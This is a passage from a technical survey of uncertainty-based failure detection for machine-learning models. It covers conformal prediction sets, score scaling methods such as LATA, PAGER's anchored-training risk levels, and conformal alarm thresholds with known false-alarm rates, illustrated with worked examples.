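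The tests used 13 regression datasets and a 90% coverage target, which all methods roughly met. The main measure was the interval score, which penalises both width and misses, so lower is better. The dropout-based version of EPICSCORE scored lower than ordinary normalised intervals on 12 datasets, by up to 19%, and tied on the other. These results do not measure how well interval width detects failures.

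Cabezas and colleagues also tested EPICSCORE on CIFAR-100 images. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet, but trained and calibrated a new classifier on CIFAR-100, so the experiment did not test distribution shift. The classifier's accuracy was 47%. They compared EPICSCORE with adaptive prediction sets (APS), in which a label's score is the total probability of the labels ranked above it. EPICSCORE gave larger sets than APS to the 150 most unusual test images. When they grouped sets by size, the lowest coverage in any group was 73% for EPICSCORE and 55% for APS, against a target of 80%, so EPICSCORE's coverage depended less on set size.

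### Changing the threshold for each input

The same idea applies to classification. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues argue in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) that prediction sets built from softmax probabilities inherit the overconfidence of those probabilities. In one example, a network classified two CIFAR-100 images with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. It was right about the first but ranked the true label of the second 27th. The energy $E(x)$, the logit-based confidence score used in CORE, was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the second.

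Their method multiplies the base score by a factor $G(x)$ that is close to $E(x)$ when the energy is large. A label enters the set if

$$S(x,y)\,G(x)\le\hat q,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad S(x,y)\le\frac{\hat q}{G(x)}.$$

Scaling the score is therefore the same as giving each input its own threshold. The misclassified image's threshold is about 2.3 times as high as the other image's, so its prediction set can include more labels. Dividing by $\sigma$ works the same way, with $1/\sigma$ in place of $G$.

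Akhavan Attar and colleagues then tested the CIFAR-100 network on scene images from Places365, treating every image as belonging to an unknown class. The table gives average set sizes for APS and RAPS, a variant that penalises large sets.

| Method and target coverage | CIFAR-100, without energy | CIFAR-100, with energy | Places365, without energy | Places365, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS, 90% | 3.17 | 3.16 | 6.18 | 86.76 |
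| RAPS, 90% | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.70 | 5.53 |
| APS, 95% | 6.91 | 6.49 | 14.91 | 93.40 |
| RAPS, 95% | 8.17 | 6.18 | 8.95 | 9.05 |

Ordinary RAPS sets at 95% were hardly larger on scenes than on familiar images, so their size was almost no use as a warning. Adding energy to the score helped APS far more than RAPS, whose penalty keeps sets small even when the input is unfamiliar. Even if the average set is large, many scenes may still have received one confident label. These results also do not show that combining energy with a conformal score gives a better alarm than energy alone, since a monitor could threshold energy directly without building any set.

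In the fruit problem, a designer could divide the score $1-\hat p(y\mid x)$ by $1+d_M(x)$, where $d_M$ is the distance to the nearest class average. Each set then depends on both softmax confidence and distance. With 95% coverage on ordinary apples and pears, the five items get these sets:

| Item | Prediction | Score $1-\hat p$ | Score divided by $1+d_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pear | pear, right | {pear} | {pear} |
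| Long apple | pear, wrong | {apple, pear} | {apple, pear} |
| Lemon | pear, wrong | {pear} | {apple, pear} |
| Dark red apple | apple, right | {apple} | {apple, pear} |
| Cucumber | pear, wrong | {pear} | {apple, pear} |

The scaled sets flag all three failures and raise one false alarm, just like the earlier monitor that stopped when either score was high. But they are less informative on ordinary fruit, because anything more than about 1.4 from the nearest average gets both labels, however clear its shape. That includes over a quarter of ordinary apples and pears.

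### LATA

Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues scale the score in the opposite direction in *LATA* (2026). They work with medical vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Their score is

$$S^*(x,y)=S(x,y)\,\big(1+\lambda u(x)\big)-\eta\,a_y(x).$$

A separate network, trained on other labelled images to recognise the model's mistakes, outputs the failure probability $u(x)$ and $a_y(x)$, which is high for labels that look plausible for the image. The default weights are $\lambda=0.5$ and $\eta=0.25$. LATA also smooths the class probabilities across similar images before computing the score.

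Bozorgtabar and colleagues say that the factor $1+\lambda u$ protects coverage by raising the scores of hard inputs. It does raise the calibrated threshold for all inputs, but it also makes the effective threshold lower for hard inputs than for easy ones. Suppose $S=1-\hat p$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\hat q=0.9$, and ignore the plausibility term. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.14 if $u=0.1$, but 0.38 if $u=0.9$. An image with class probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 gets all three labels at $u=0.1$ but only one at $u=0.9$, even though the prediction is more likely to be wrong at $u=0.9$. Set size is therefore a poor warning of failure here, and a monitor would do better to use $u$ directly.

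The experiments covered nine tasks with tissue samples, eye images and chest X-rays, using 16 labelled calibration images per class. At a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction had 89.0% coverage and an average set size of 3.99, while the full method had 90.0% coverage and an average size of 3.07. Most of the reduction came from smoothing, which alone reduced the size to 3.14. Adding only the failure probability to the ordinary score reduced the size to 3.95, but also made coverage more even across classes. The results support using LATA to make sets smaller, but not to detect failures.

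A designer can easily lose the coverage guarantee. In one comparison, training an extra classifier on the calibration labels and then calibrating on the same images reduced the average set size to 2.40, but coverage fell to 84.2%.

### Using OOD scores to build the sets

Novello and colleagues built conformal prediction sets from OOD scores. They computed each score separately for every class of CIFAR-10, converted the scores into softmax-like values that sum to 1, and calibrated them on 2,000 images. At a target coverage of 99.5%, the average set size was 1.85 labels for the Mahalanobis distance, 2.44 for softmax and 2.57 for nearest-neighbour distance. Another OOD score averaged 9.57 of the ten labels. At 95%, the three better scores all gave sets of about one label.

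A method can produce smaller sets on familiar images without giving better warnings on unfamiliar ones. Converting distances into values that add up to 1 keeps only the differences between classes, which is also the weakness of softmax. The cucumber stands out because it is far from both averages, 9 from the pear and 11 from the apple. Applying softmax to the negative distances removes that information and gives "pear" a value of 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.86 for the ordinary pear.

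### Large sets and empty sets

With the score $1-\hat p$, a set has more than one label when the second-largest probability is at least $1-\hat q$. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) tests this condition as a way to detect misclassifications. The condition only thresholds the second-largest probability, so it adds no information to the classifier's output. Large sets can still be useful for deciding what to do next. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) suggests running a classifier that needs little compute first, and one that needs more only when the first produces a large set.

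A set is empty when the top class's probability falls below $1-\hat q$. This happens mainly with accurate classifiers, whose calibrated thresholds are strict. If $\hat q=0.2$, a label needs a probability of at least 0.8, so an image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets no label. No set can contain two labels at this threshold, so greater uncertainty makes the average set smaller. A monitor that flags only large sets would miss this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a rule that abstains when the set is empty or exceeds a size limit.

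Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, in *An Uncertainty Quantification Method Based on Evidence theory and Conformal Prediction*, designed a score to produce empty sets on strange inputs. Their network gives each class $k$ a positive amount of evidence $e_k$, roughly $e^{z_k}$, and computes

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{K+\sum_j e_j},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. If there is little evidence for any class, all the probabilities are close to $1/K$ and no label passes a strict threshold. Unlike softmax, this formula distinguishes logits of 12 and 5 from logits of −5 and −12, giving the top class 0.999 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

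On handwritten digits, with a target coverage of 99%, 0.23% of ordinary test images received empty sets. Adding heavy noise raised this share to 27.8% and reduced the average set size from 1.00 to 0.73. That is a clear response to the shift, but 71.6% of the noisy images still received exactly one label. At most 10.5% of the sets for noisy images contained the right digit, so at least 85% of the single labels were wrong. When the inputs were pictures of clothing, 69.4% received a single digit as their label.

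### Single-label sets

The error rate among single-label sets can exceed $\alpha$. In the fruit problem, using the score $1-\hat p$ at 95% coverage, 31% of ordinary fruit get both labels. Those sets always contain the right label, so all the errors fall on the other 69%, and 7.3% of single labels are wrong.

The difference can be much larger. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker give a two-class example in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025). One system gives 80% of patients a correct single label, 10% both labels and 10% a wrong single label. Another gives 90% both labels and 10% a wrong single label. Both have 90% coverage, but single labels are right 89% of the time in the first system and never in the second.

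On photographs of skin lesions, Mehrtens and colleagues found that single-label conformal sets were more reliable than average. They attribute this to the network's confidence, which a monitor could use without building sets. They recommend selective prediction with a guarantee on accepted answers instead. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares the two approaches on MASSIVE, a collection of user requests. Conformal sets with a 90% coverage target contained 1.67 labels on average. A selective rule that limits the probability of accepting a wrong answer gave single answers to 94.0% of requests, with a guaranteed risk of 6.3%.

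Distribution shift removes even the average guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a tumour classifier on tissue slides from three clinics, and its coverage missed the target on slides from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the target coverage, but recalibration requires labels from every new site.

Average coverage can hide such a problem until the inputs change. Suppose a regression model's intervals have 95% coverage but always miss in one region, which contains 2% of the calibration inputs. Coverage elsewhere is about 97%. If half of all inputs later come from that region, overall coverage falls to about 48%, while the intervals there remain as narrow as before. This could happen for PAGER's function with a hidden drop. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a quantile of 2, the interval extends only 1 unit either side of the prediction, which may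 be off by about 20.

### Testing set size as a failure detector

Using set size as a measure of uncertainty has some theoretical support. Zhang and Bates prove in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) that extra information reduces set size by an amount between two generalised measures of information, apart from errors due to the model and finite calibration data. This relates average set size to how informative the inputs are, but it doesn't show that a large set identifies a wrong prediction.

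Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested set size more directly in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026). They used it both to decide which predictions to withhold and to detect distribution shift. Set size is a coarse score because, with $K$ classes, it can take at most $K+1$ values. The alternative is to use the conformal p-value of every label. The prediction set contains the labels whose p-values exceed $\alpha$.

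Suppose three inputs have these p-values and $\alpha=0.05$:

| Input | Largest p-value | Second-largest | Third | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |

Set size treats these inputs alike, but the second-largest p-value shows that B has a stronger competing label than A. Chau and colleagues found that this value and other summaries of the p-values often ranked inputs better than set size did. They also beat summaries of the ordinary class probabilities, but only for some tasks and conformal scores. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) likewise uses the coverage level at which a second label enters the set, because set size can take too few values when there are few classes.

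These summaries do not carry over to regression. Chau and colleagues prove that, for common regression scores, summaries based only on the p-values are the same for every input, even where the intervals differ in width. A regression monitor therefore has to measure interval width in the units of $y$.

In classification, the second-largest p-value cannot distinguish B from C, but the largest can, since it is low when no label fits well. A monitor could use the largest p-value to measure non-conformity and the second-largest to measure uncertainty. The two contain separate information only if the base score measures fit to the training data. With softmax probabilities, the cucumber's largest p-value is close to 1.

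## Sorting regression predictions into risk levels

A normalised interval gives no warning where its uncertainty estimate is wrongly low. PAGER, short for Principled Analysis of Generalization Errors in Regressors, adds a separate non-conformity score for such cases. It uses the uncertainty and non-conformity scores to sort a batch of unlabelled test inputs into four risk levels, without merging the scores into one number. In this section, a failure is an error above the tolerance. PAGER's tests set the tolerance so that the largest 20% of errors in each test set count as failures.

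Thiagarajan and colleagues argue that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for detecting failure. Their main example is the function with the hidden drop, where inputs in a gap in the training data had low uncertainty and large errors. With a better-placed training set, uncertainty was still unreliable between 4.5 and 5, where the model had to extrapolate and could drift from the true curve. PAGER rated both regions as moderate risk.

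There is also a theoretical reason to expect such cases. *Position* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty estimates can't account for estimation bias, such as an error shared by every member of an ensemble, because they are made without access to the true distribution.

### Anchored training

PAGER computes both scores from one network, which must be trained in an unusual way. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues introduced the training method in *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (2022). They began by training an ensemble whose members all had the same starting weights, subtracting a different constant $c$ from each member's copy of the data. The members still learned slightly different functions and disagreed most where training data were missing.

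Subtracting a constant looks harmless, since it leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. But in a very wide network, the influence of one training input on the prediction at another depends on their dot product, which does change:

$$(x_i-c)\cdot(x_j-c)=x_i\cdot x_j-c\cdot(x_i+x_j-c).$$

Each constant therefore makes the network generalise a little differently.

Anchored training gets a similar effect from a single network. For each training input $x$, it draws another training input $r$, called the anchor, and gives the network the pair $(r,\,x-r)$. The target is still $x$'s own value $y$. During training, the same $x$ appears with many anchors, so the network learns to give the same answer whichever anchor it receives. Training doesn't enforce this agreement on inputs far from the training data.

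At test time, forward anchoring pairs the new input with $K$ training anchors. The prediction is the average $\mu(x)$ of the network's outputs, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation,

$$\sigma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F(r_k,\,x-r_k)-\mu(x)\big)^2}.$$

Ten to twenty anchors are usually enough. Training needs nothing extra except a larger first layer, but a finished network must be retrained to use the method. As with an ensemble, the outputs may happen to agree on an unfamiliar input, making the uncertainty misleadingly low.

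*On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* (2024) later changed the training procedure by sometimes replacing the anchor with zeros while leaving the difference $x-r$ unchanged. This improved accuracy over both ordinary and original anchored training when the pool of anchors was large. Better accuracy alone would not make the spread over anchors a better guide to error.

### Reverse anchoring

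PAGER measures non-conformity by swapping the roles, so that the test input becomes the anchor and the network has to predict the known targets of training examples from it. Suppose a network has learned $x^2$ from the training inputs 1, 2 and 4 and then receives the test input 3. The outputs in this table are invented.

| Training input and target | Forward pair | Output for the test input | Reverse pair | Output for the training input | Error |
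|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, target 1 | (1, 2) | 8.6 | (3, −2) | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2, target 4 | (2, 1) | 9.1 | (3, −1) | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 4, target 16 | (4, −1) | 9.3 | (3, 1) | 14.9 | 1.1 |

The prediction is 9.0 and the uncertainty is 0.36. The manifold non-conformity is the largest reverse error, 1.1. In general,

$$s_{\text{recovery}}(x)=\max_k\big|y_k-F(x,\,r_k-x)\big|,$$

where $k$ runs over perhaps 100 randomly chosen training examples. If $x$ resembles the training inputs, the reverse pair looks like a pair from training and the network should recover the target. An unfamiliar $x$ makes an unfamiliar anchor, so the errors should be larger.

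The table doesn't include the true value at 3. That value is −11 if the function has the hidden drop and 9 if it doesn't, but both scores are the same either way. So in its own example, PAGER detected that the inputs were unusual for the network, not that the function dropped. The alarm was correct because of the drop. Without the drop, the same alarm on the same training data could have been false.

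Taking the maximum also makes the score sensitive to bad training data. If one of the 100 targets is wrong by 10 and the network has not memorised it, nearly every test input will have a score of about 10 or more, which hides smaller differences between inputs.

Far from the training data, the network may fail to recover any target, and the recovery score then can't distinguish bad inputs from worse ones. For this case, Thiagarajan and colleagues propose a different score, which measures how far the test input would have to move before it worked as an anchor:

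1. Start with a copy $\bar x$ of the test input.
2. Compute the network's average error in recovering the training targets from $\bar x$.
3. Add a penalty if $\bar x$ stops looking plausible. An anchored autoencoder computes this penalty by trying to reconstruct $\bar x$ with $x$ as the anchor, and $x$ with $\bar x$ as the anchor.
4. Adjust $\bar x$ by gradient descent to reduce the sum, and repeat.
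5. Use the distance moved, $\lVert x-\bar x\rVert$, as the score.

For 1,000 one-dimensional inputs on a single GPU, the recovery score took 1.55 seconds, DEUP's error predictor 18.2, DataSUITE 29.8 and the movement score 40.9. DataSUITE uses an autoencoder and conformal calibration to measure how inconsistent an input is with the training data.

### From two scores to four levels

PAGER splits the batch into three uncertainty bins, which contain the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. It does the same for non-conformity, and the nine combinations give four risk levels:

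| | Low non-conformity | Middle non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low uncertainty** | In-distribution | In-distribution | Low risk |
| **Middle uncertainty** | Low risk | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| **High uncertainty** | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | High risk |

"In-distribution" is PAGER's name for the safest level, whether or not an input in it really comes from the training distribution.

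Uncertainty sets the starting risk level, and non-conformity in the top quarter raises it by one, so the grid's low and middle non-conformity columns are identical. The next table applies this rule to invented inputs for a model that predicts the temperature of a chemical reactor. Its numbers are percentiles, with non-conformity ranked among inputs in the same uncertainty bin.

| Situation | Uncertainty | Non-conformity | Level |
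|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10 | 40 | In-distribution |
| New combination of familiar readings, with outputs that agree | 15 | 95 | Low risk |
| Flow slightly above the training range | 60 | 50 | Low risk |
| Readings from a drifting sensor | 60 | 90 | Moderate risk |
| Start-up, with few training examples | 90 | 30 | Moderate risk |
| New catalyst at a much higher pressure | 95 | 98 | High risk |

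A non-conformity score is supposed to catch inputs like the new combination of readings, where the model's uncertainty is low but the input is unusual. PAGER still puts this input at low risk, the same level as a small and possibly harmless change in flow. In the hidden-drop example, inputs could reach moderate risk only because their uncertainty, though low compared with their error, was not in the lowest quarter of the batch. If a monitor raises an alarm at moderate risk, non-conformity alone can never trigger it for the quarter of predictions with the lowest uncertainty.

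### Tests with missing target ranges

Thiagarajan and colleagues removed part of the target range from the training data and tested on the full range. In the "gaps" design, the model trained on examples with targets below the 30th or above the 60th percentile. In the "tails" design, it trained only on examples with targets below the 70th percentile. The main tests used six tabular datasets, including two mathematical functions, two simulated robot arms, Boston house prices and the control surfaces of an F-16.

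Selecting examples by target makes the task harder than it would be under ordinary covariate shift. If two identical houses sold for different prices because of noise, "tails" could keep the cheaper sale and drop the more expensive one, so even a model that fit the remaining data perfectly would predict prices that are too low.

For the evaluation, inputs rated in-distribution or low risk count as accepted, and the rest as flagged. The false-negative rate is the share of accepted inputs whose error is among the largest 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of flagged inputs whose error is among the smallest 20%. Random sorting would give about 20% for both. The table shows averages over the six datasets, in percent.

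| Training data | Measure | DEUP | DataSUITE | PAGER, recovery score | PAGER, movement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | False negatives | 13.6 | 17.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Gaps | False positives | 14.1 | 13.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tails | False negatives | 11.6 | 14.8 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Tails | False positives | 10.9 | 15.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

PAGER's rates were roughly half of DEUP's. It also did better on two datasets with more natural shifts. When models were trained on video-game players from some leagues and tested on players from others, the false-negative rate was 4.4% for PAGER with the recovery score and 7.8% for DEUP. On data about drugs and their targets, where the shift was between time periods, the rates were 9.3% and 16.5%.

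These percentages overstate how well the detectors catch failures. PAGER accepts 62.5% of a batch, so a false-negative rate of 7.8% means it misses $0.078\times0.625/0.2$, or 24%, of all failures. At the same acceptance rate, DEUP misses 43%, and random sorting would miss 62.5%.

Some of the differences also come from very few inputs. On the house prices with "tails", the published false-negative rates of 1.05% for the recovery score and 2.11% for DEUP are consistent with one and two failures among 95 accepted houses. On one of the robot arms with "gaps", the rates are consistent with 8 failures for PAGER and 22 for DEUP among 125 accepted inputs, which is a more convincing difference.

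Baselines did best in some tests. On Levy, one of the mathematical functions, DEUP had the lowest false-negative rate with "gaps", at 9.3%, compared with 10.7% for the movement score and 10.9% for the recovery score. On a robot arm, DEUP was best on one of the two "confusion" measures and DataSUITE on the other.

Confusion measures how much the errors at neighbouring levels overlap. For the two safest levels, it is the 90th percentile of error at the in-distribution level divided by the 10th percentile at low risk. A lower ratio is better, and a value above 1 means the ranges overlap. The ratio for the two riskiest levels, moderate and high, is defined the same way.

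Every ratio in the six-dataset tests was above 1, but the size of the ratio is hard to interpret. It would be about 13 if errors at both levels had the same normal distribution centred on zero. With "gaps", PAGER's average ratio for the two safest levels was 13.2 with the recovery score and 10.3 with the movement score. For the two riskiest levels, the averages were 6.7 and 6.6. These results suggest that PAGER distinguishes moderate from high risk better than it distinguishes the two safest levels, although real errors need not be normal and a few large ones at a safe level can raise the ratio.

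The results also give little reason to use the movement score. It was designed to separate the riskiest inputs, but it barely improved that separation with "gaps" and takes 26 times as long. Noisy training data may be an exception, because Thiagarajan and colleagues found the movement score more reliable after adding noise to a quarter of the training inputs.

### How much each score contributes

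PAGER adds a non-conformity score and also measures uncertainty differently from DEUP, so comparing the two methods doesn't separate the effects of these changes. An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, can separate them. Thiagarajan and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 90 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle, leaving out angles between 45 and 70 degrees. They sorted the test images by uncertainty alone, by the non-conformity score alone, and by both.

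| Scores used | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 12.54% | 13.45% |
| Non-conformity only | 13.08% | 13.24% |
| Both | 5.05% | 10.38% |

Neither score was clearly better alone. Using them together lowered both the false positive rate and the share of failures missed, with the larger gain in false positives. If each method accepts 62.5% of images, the share of failures missed falls only from about 42% to 32%.

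The exact size of the gain is uncertain because an earlier version of the paper gave different false-positive and false-negative rates for the combination on the same task (3.3% and 7.8%). In that version, uncertainty from anchoring had lower rates of both errors than DEUP even without a non-conformity score, so part of PAGER's advantage over DEUP comes from a better uncertainty estimate.

The earlier version also compared the scores on four one-dimensional functions, and in its reported results the combination beat both single scores on every measure. However, one row of results for the recovery score matches the movement score's numbers in another table. With the recovery score's own numbers, uncertainty alone beats the combination on one function, with an error rate of 6.0% against 6.7%, but the other results still favour the combination. As of December 2026, PAGER seems to have no published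 independent replication.

### Ratings that depend on the batch

PAGER sets its cutoffs from the test batch, so each input's rating is relative to the rest of the batch. It appears to compute the non-conformity cutoffs separately within each uncertainty bin, which would fix the shares of inputs at 18.75% in-distribution, 43.75% low risk, 31.25% moderate risk and 6.25% high risk. The published results on the robot arm fit this reading. Of 200 inputs, these shares give 125 accepted and 75 flagged, and the published rates are multiples of 1/125 for accepted inputs and 1/75 for flagged ones.

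In a batch of 1,000 predictions that are all within tolerance, PAGER would flag 375 and rate about 62 of those as high risk. If all 1,000 were failures, it would still accept 625. Its risk levels are reasonable for deciding which predictions an engineer should check first, but not for deciding whether any need checking.

An input's rating can also change because the other inputs in its batch change, even if the input and the model stay the same. Suppose an input is at the 80th percentile for uncertainty in a normal week, which puts it at moderate risk or higher. The next week, half of the batch comes from a faulty sensor and has far higher uncertainty. The same input is now at the 40th percentile and drops to low risk unless its non-conformity is high.

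Fixed cutoffs from a reference set would prevent this and let the monitor rate inputs one at a time. PAGER has no calibration set from which to compute them, and for the same reason it offers no error guarantee.

### Other detectors for regression

PAGER's premise is that uncertainty ranks errors badly on unfamiliar data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) found more mixed results in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. On ordinary test data, the conformal methods' 95% intervals covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always returned an interval.

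The deep ensembles nevertheless ranked their errors correctly under shift. Their intervals had poor coverage because they were too narrow overall. Uncertainty can therefore sort inputs well even when coverage is poor, and a method that uses only ranks, as PAGER does, avoids the problem of scale.

One dataset that Lawal and colleagues used shows a limit of both PAGER scores. Between autumn and a pollution sensor's first winter, cold and ageing changed the relation between its readings and the true carbon monoxide level. On any single input feature, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range. A score computed from familiar-looking readings and old targets can't show that this relation has changed.

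In materials science, several detectors rely on the density of the training data around an input. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that inputs in sparse regions generally had both larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates. Non-conformity can therefore signal both likely errors and unreliable uncertainty estimates. In *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, Willimetz and Grajciar (2025) apply a nearest-neighbour version of the density score to simulations of atoms, where it needs one model instead of an ensemble.

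*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) reports an uncertainty estimate and two density-based flags alongside each prediction, for 33 material properties. One flag indicates whether to trust the prediction, and the other whether to trust the uncertainty estimate. The flags' cutoffs are set during development, partly by finding where the model does worse than a naive one. Unlike PAGER's levels, the flags don't depend on the other samples in the batch.

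*Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) combines two learned signals instead. Its model, SelPI, outputs an interval, a point prediction inside it and two acceptance scores. One score is trained to reject inputs whose interval is likely to miss the true value, and the other to reject inputs whose point prediction is likely to be far off. The model gives a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. If each threshold accepts 85% of inputs, the two could reject entirely different inputs and leave 70%, so training includes a penalty that keeps the joint share from falling below that.

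There are two scores because interval width detects large point errors but not interval misses. Across 18 tabular datasets, width predicted large point errors with an AUROC of 0.72, but interval misses with only 0.38. Wide intervals missed less often than narrow ones, so a monitor that rejects wide intervals tends to keep the misses. With the same underlying predictor, SelPI's learned selection beat width on a combined interval score on all 18 datasets. Its advantage was larger when noise varied more between inputs, and disappeared on nearly noise-free problems. Both scores are learned from training examples, however, so neither is guaranteed to reject an input unlike any of those examples.

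Some competing methods predict the size of the error directly. *Beyond the Norms* (2024) defines failure as an error above a specified size, estimates the distribution of possible errors at each input, and scores the spread of that distribution. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) applies a DEUP-style error predictor to a model that ranks stocks by expected return. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was only about 0.19, and the predictor relied most on each stock's position in the model's ranking. A score for individual stocks was unsuited to the decline in the model's accuracy across the whole market from 2024, so the paper adds a separate check on whether to trust the model at all in the current period.

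## Setting alarm thresholds with a known false-alarm rate

PAGER sets its cutoffs from the batch it is rating, so its false-alarm rate isn't known in advance. A conformal threshold instead comes from a calibration set of ordinary inputs. This lets the monitor rate inputs one at a time and puts a known upper limit on its alarm rate for ordinary inputs. In this section, a failure is a wrong label or an error above the tolerance.

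### From a score to an alarm

For a single score, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ ordinary inputs that played no part in training. They need no labels if the score doesn't use any.
2. Compute their scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, with higher values for more suspicious inputs.
3. Score the new input and compute its conformal p-value,

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

4. Raise an alarm if $p\le\alpha$.

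If four of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, then $p=5/100=0.05$, which triggers an alarm at $\alpha=0.1$ but not at $\alpha=0.01$. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$. One threshold is enough for separate inputs, but robots may need thresholds that vary with time because their scores change during a task.

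Novello and colleagues reverse this inequality in their equation 3, which counts the calibration scores that are no higher than the new one. Their scores are higher for more suspicious inputs, so the strangest input would get a p-value of 1 and never raise an alarm. They took the formula from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), where lower scores are more suspicious and the printed direction is correct.

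### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The limit $\alpha$ applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets, as with the coverage of prediction sets. With 99 calibration inputs and $\alpha=0.1$, the monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score. Its false-alarm rate is then the share of all ordinary inputs that score above that threshold, so the rate depends on which 99 inputs were collected.

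To see how much it varies, give each calibration score a tail share, the fraction of all ordinary inputs that score at least as high. If scores are continuous, the 99 tail shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the false-alarm rate is the tenth smallest of them. This number follows a Beta(10, 90) distribution, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. In general, the rate follows

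$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\,n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor.$$

With 999 inputs, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(100, 900) distribution, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.01. About 6% of designers with 99 inputs would get a false-alarm rate above 15%, compared with practically none of those with 999.

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and measured the false-alarm rate each set produced on more than 520,000 other images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

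The true false-alarm rate has a relative spread of roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs and $\alpha$ is the target rate, so lower targets need more data. Even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 3% chance of a true rate above 1.5%.

A designer can correct for this variation by using a stricter level than the one originally chosen. Raising an alarm only at $p\le0.088$ keeps the false-alarm rate within 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets of 999 inputs. With 99 inputs, the level has to drop to 0.06.

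Bates and colleagues provide a correction that holds for every level at once, so a designer may look at the scores before choosing a level. They find numbers $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ such that, with probability at least 90%, the $i$-th smallest tail share is no larger than $b_i$ for every $i$. The correction replaces a p-value of $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

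Those values come from the simplest version, which remains conservative however large the calibration set is. A nominal level of 10% is effectively at most about 7.5%. In another version, which finds the $b_i$ partly by simulation, the effective level approaches the nominal one as the calibration set grows.

The same correction applies to the AUROC, which depends on the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The conformal AUROC of Novello and colleagues replaces each measured rate with its upper bound and recomputes the area. At 99% confidence, the correction lowered most results on a standard image benchmark by one to two points. For example, with a CIFAR-100 network and OOD images of similar classes, the AUROC fell from 80.4% to 78.9% for softmax confidence and from 80.3% to 78.8% for nearest-neighbour distance.

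The gap between those two scores is much smaller than the correction, so it is weak evidence that one is better than the other. But both scores were tested on the same images, which makes the difference less noisy than either value alone. The correction also leaves out the uncertainty from the limited number of OOD images.

### Alarms on both scores or on either

Now suppose the monitor has an uncertainty score and a non-conformity score, each with its own p-value and its own level $\delta$. On an ordinary input, each alarm has a probability of at most $\delta$. The two can't go off together more often than either goes off alone, so

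$$P(\text{both})\le\delta,\qquad P(\text{either})\le 2\delta.$$

These limits hold no matter how the scores are related. At $\delta=0.05$, two independent scores would both raise an alarm on 0.25% of ordinary inputs, and at least one would on 9.75%. If the two scores ranked inputs identically, both figures would be 5%. If the two alarms never coincided on an ordinary input, the either-rule would reach its 10% limit.

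The table applies the rules to the fruit problem, using typical p-values for a calibration set of 999 apples and pears. Requiring both alarms is the same as comparing the larger p-value with $\delta$. Accepting either alarm at $\delta=\alpha/2$ is the same as comparing twice the smaller p-value with $\alpha$.

| Item | Prediction | Uncertainty p-value | Distance p-value | Larger | Twice the smaller |
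|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pear | pear, right | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Long apple | pear, wrong | 0.048 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.096 |
| Lemon | pear, wrong | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| Dark red apple | apple, right | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
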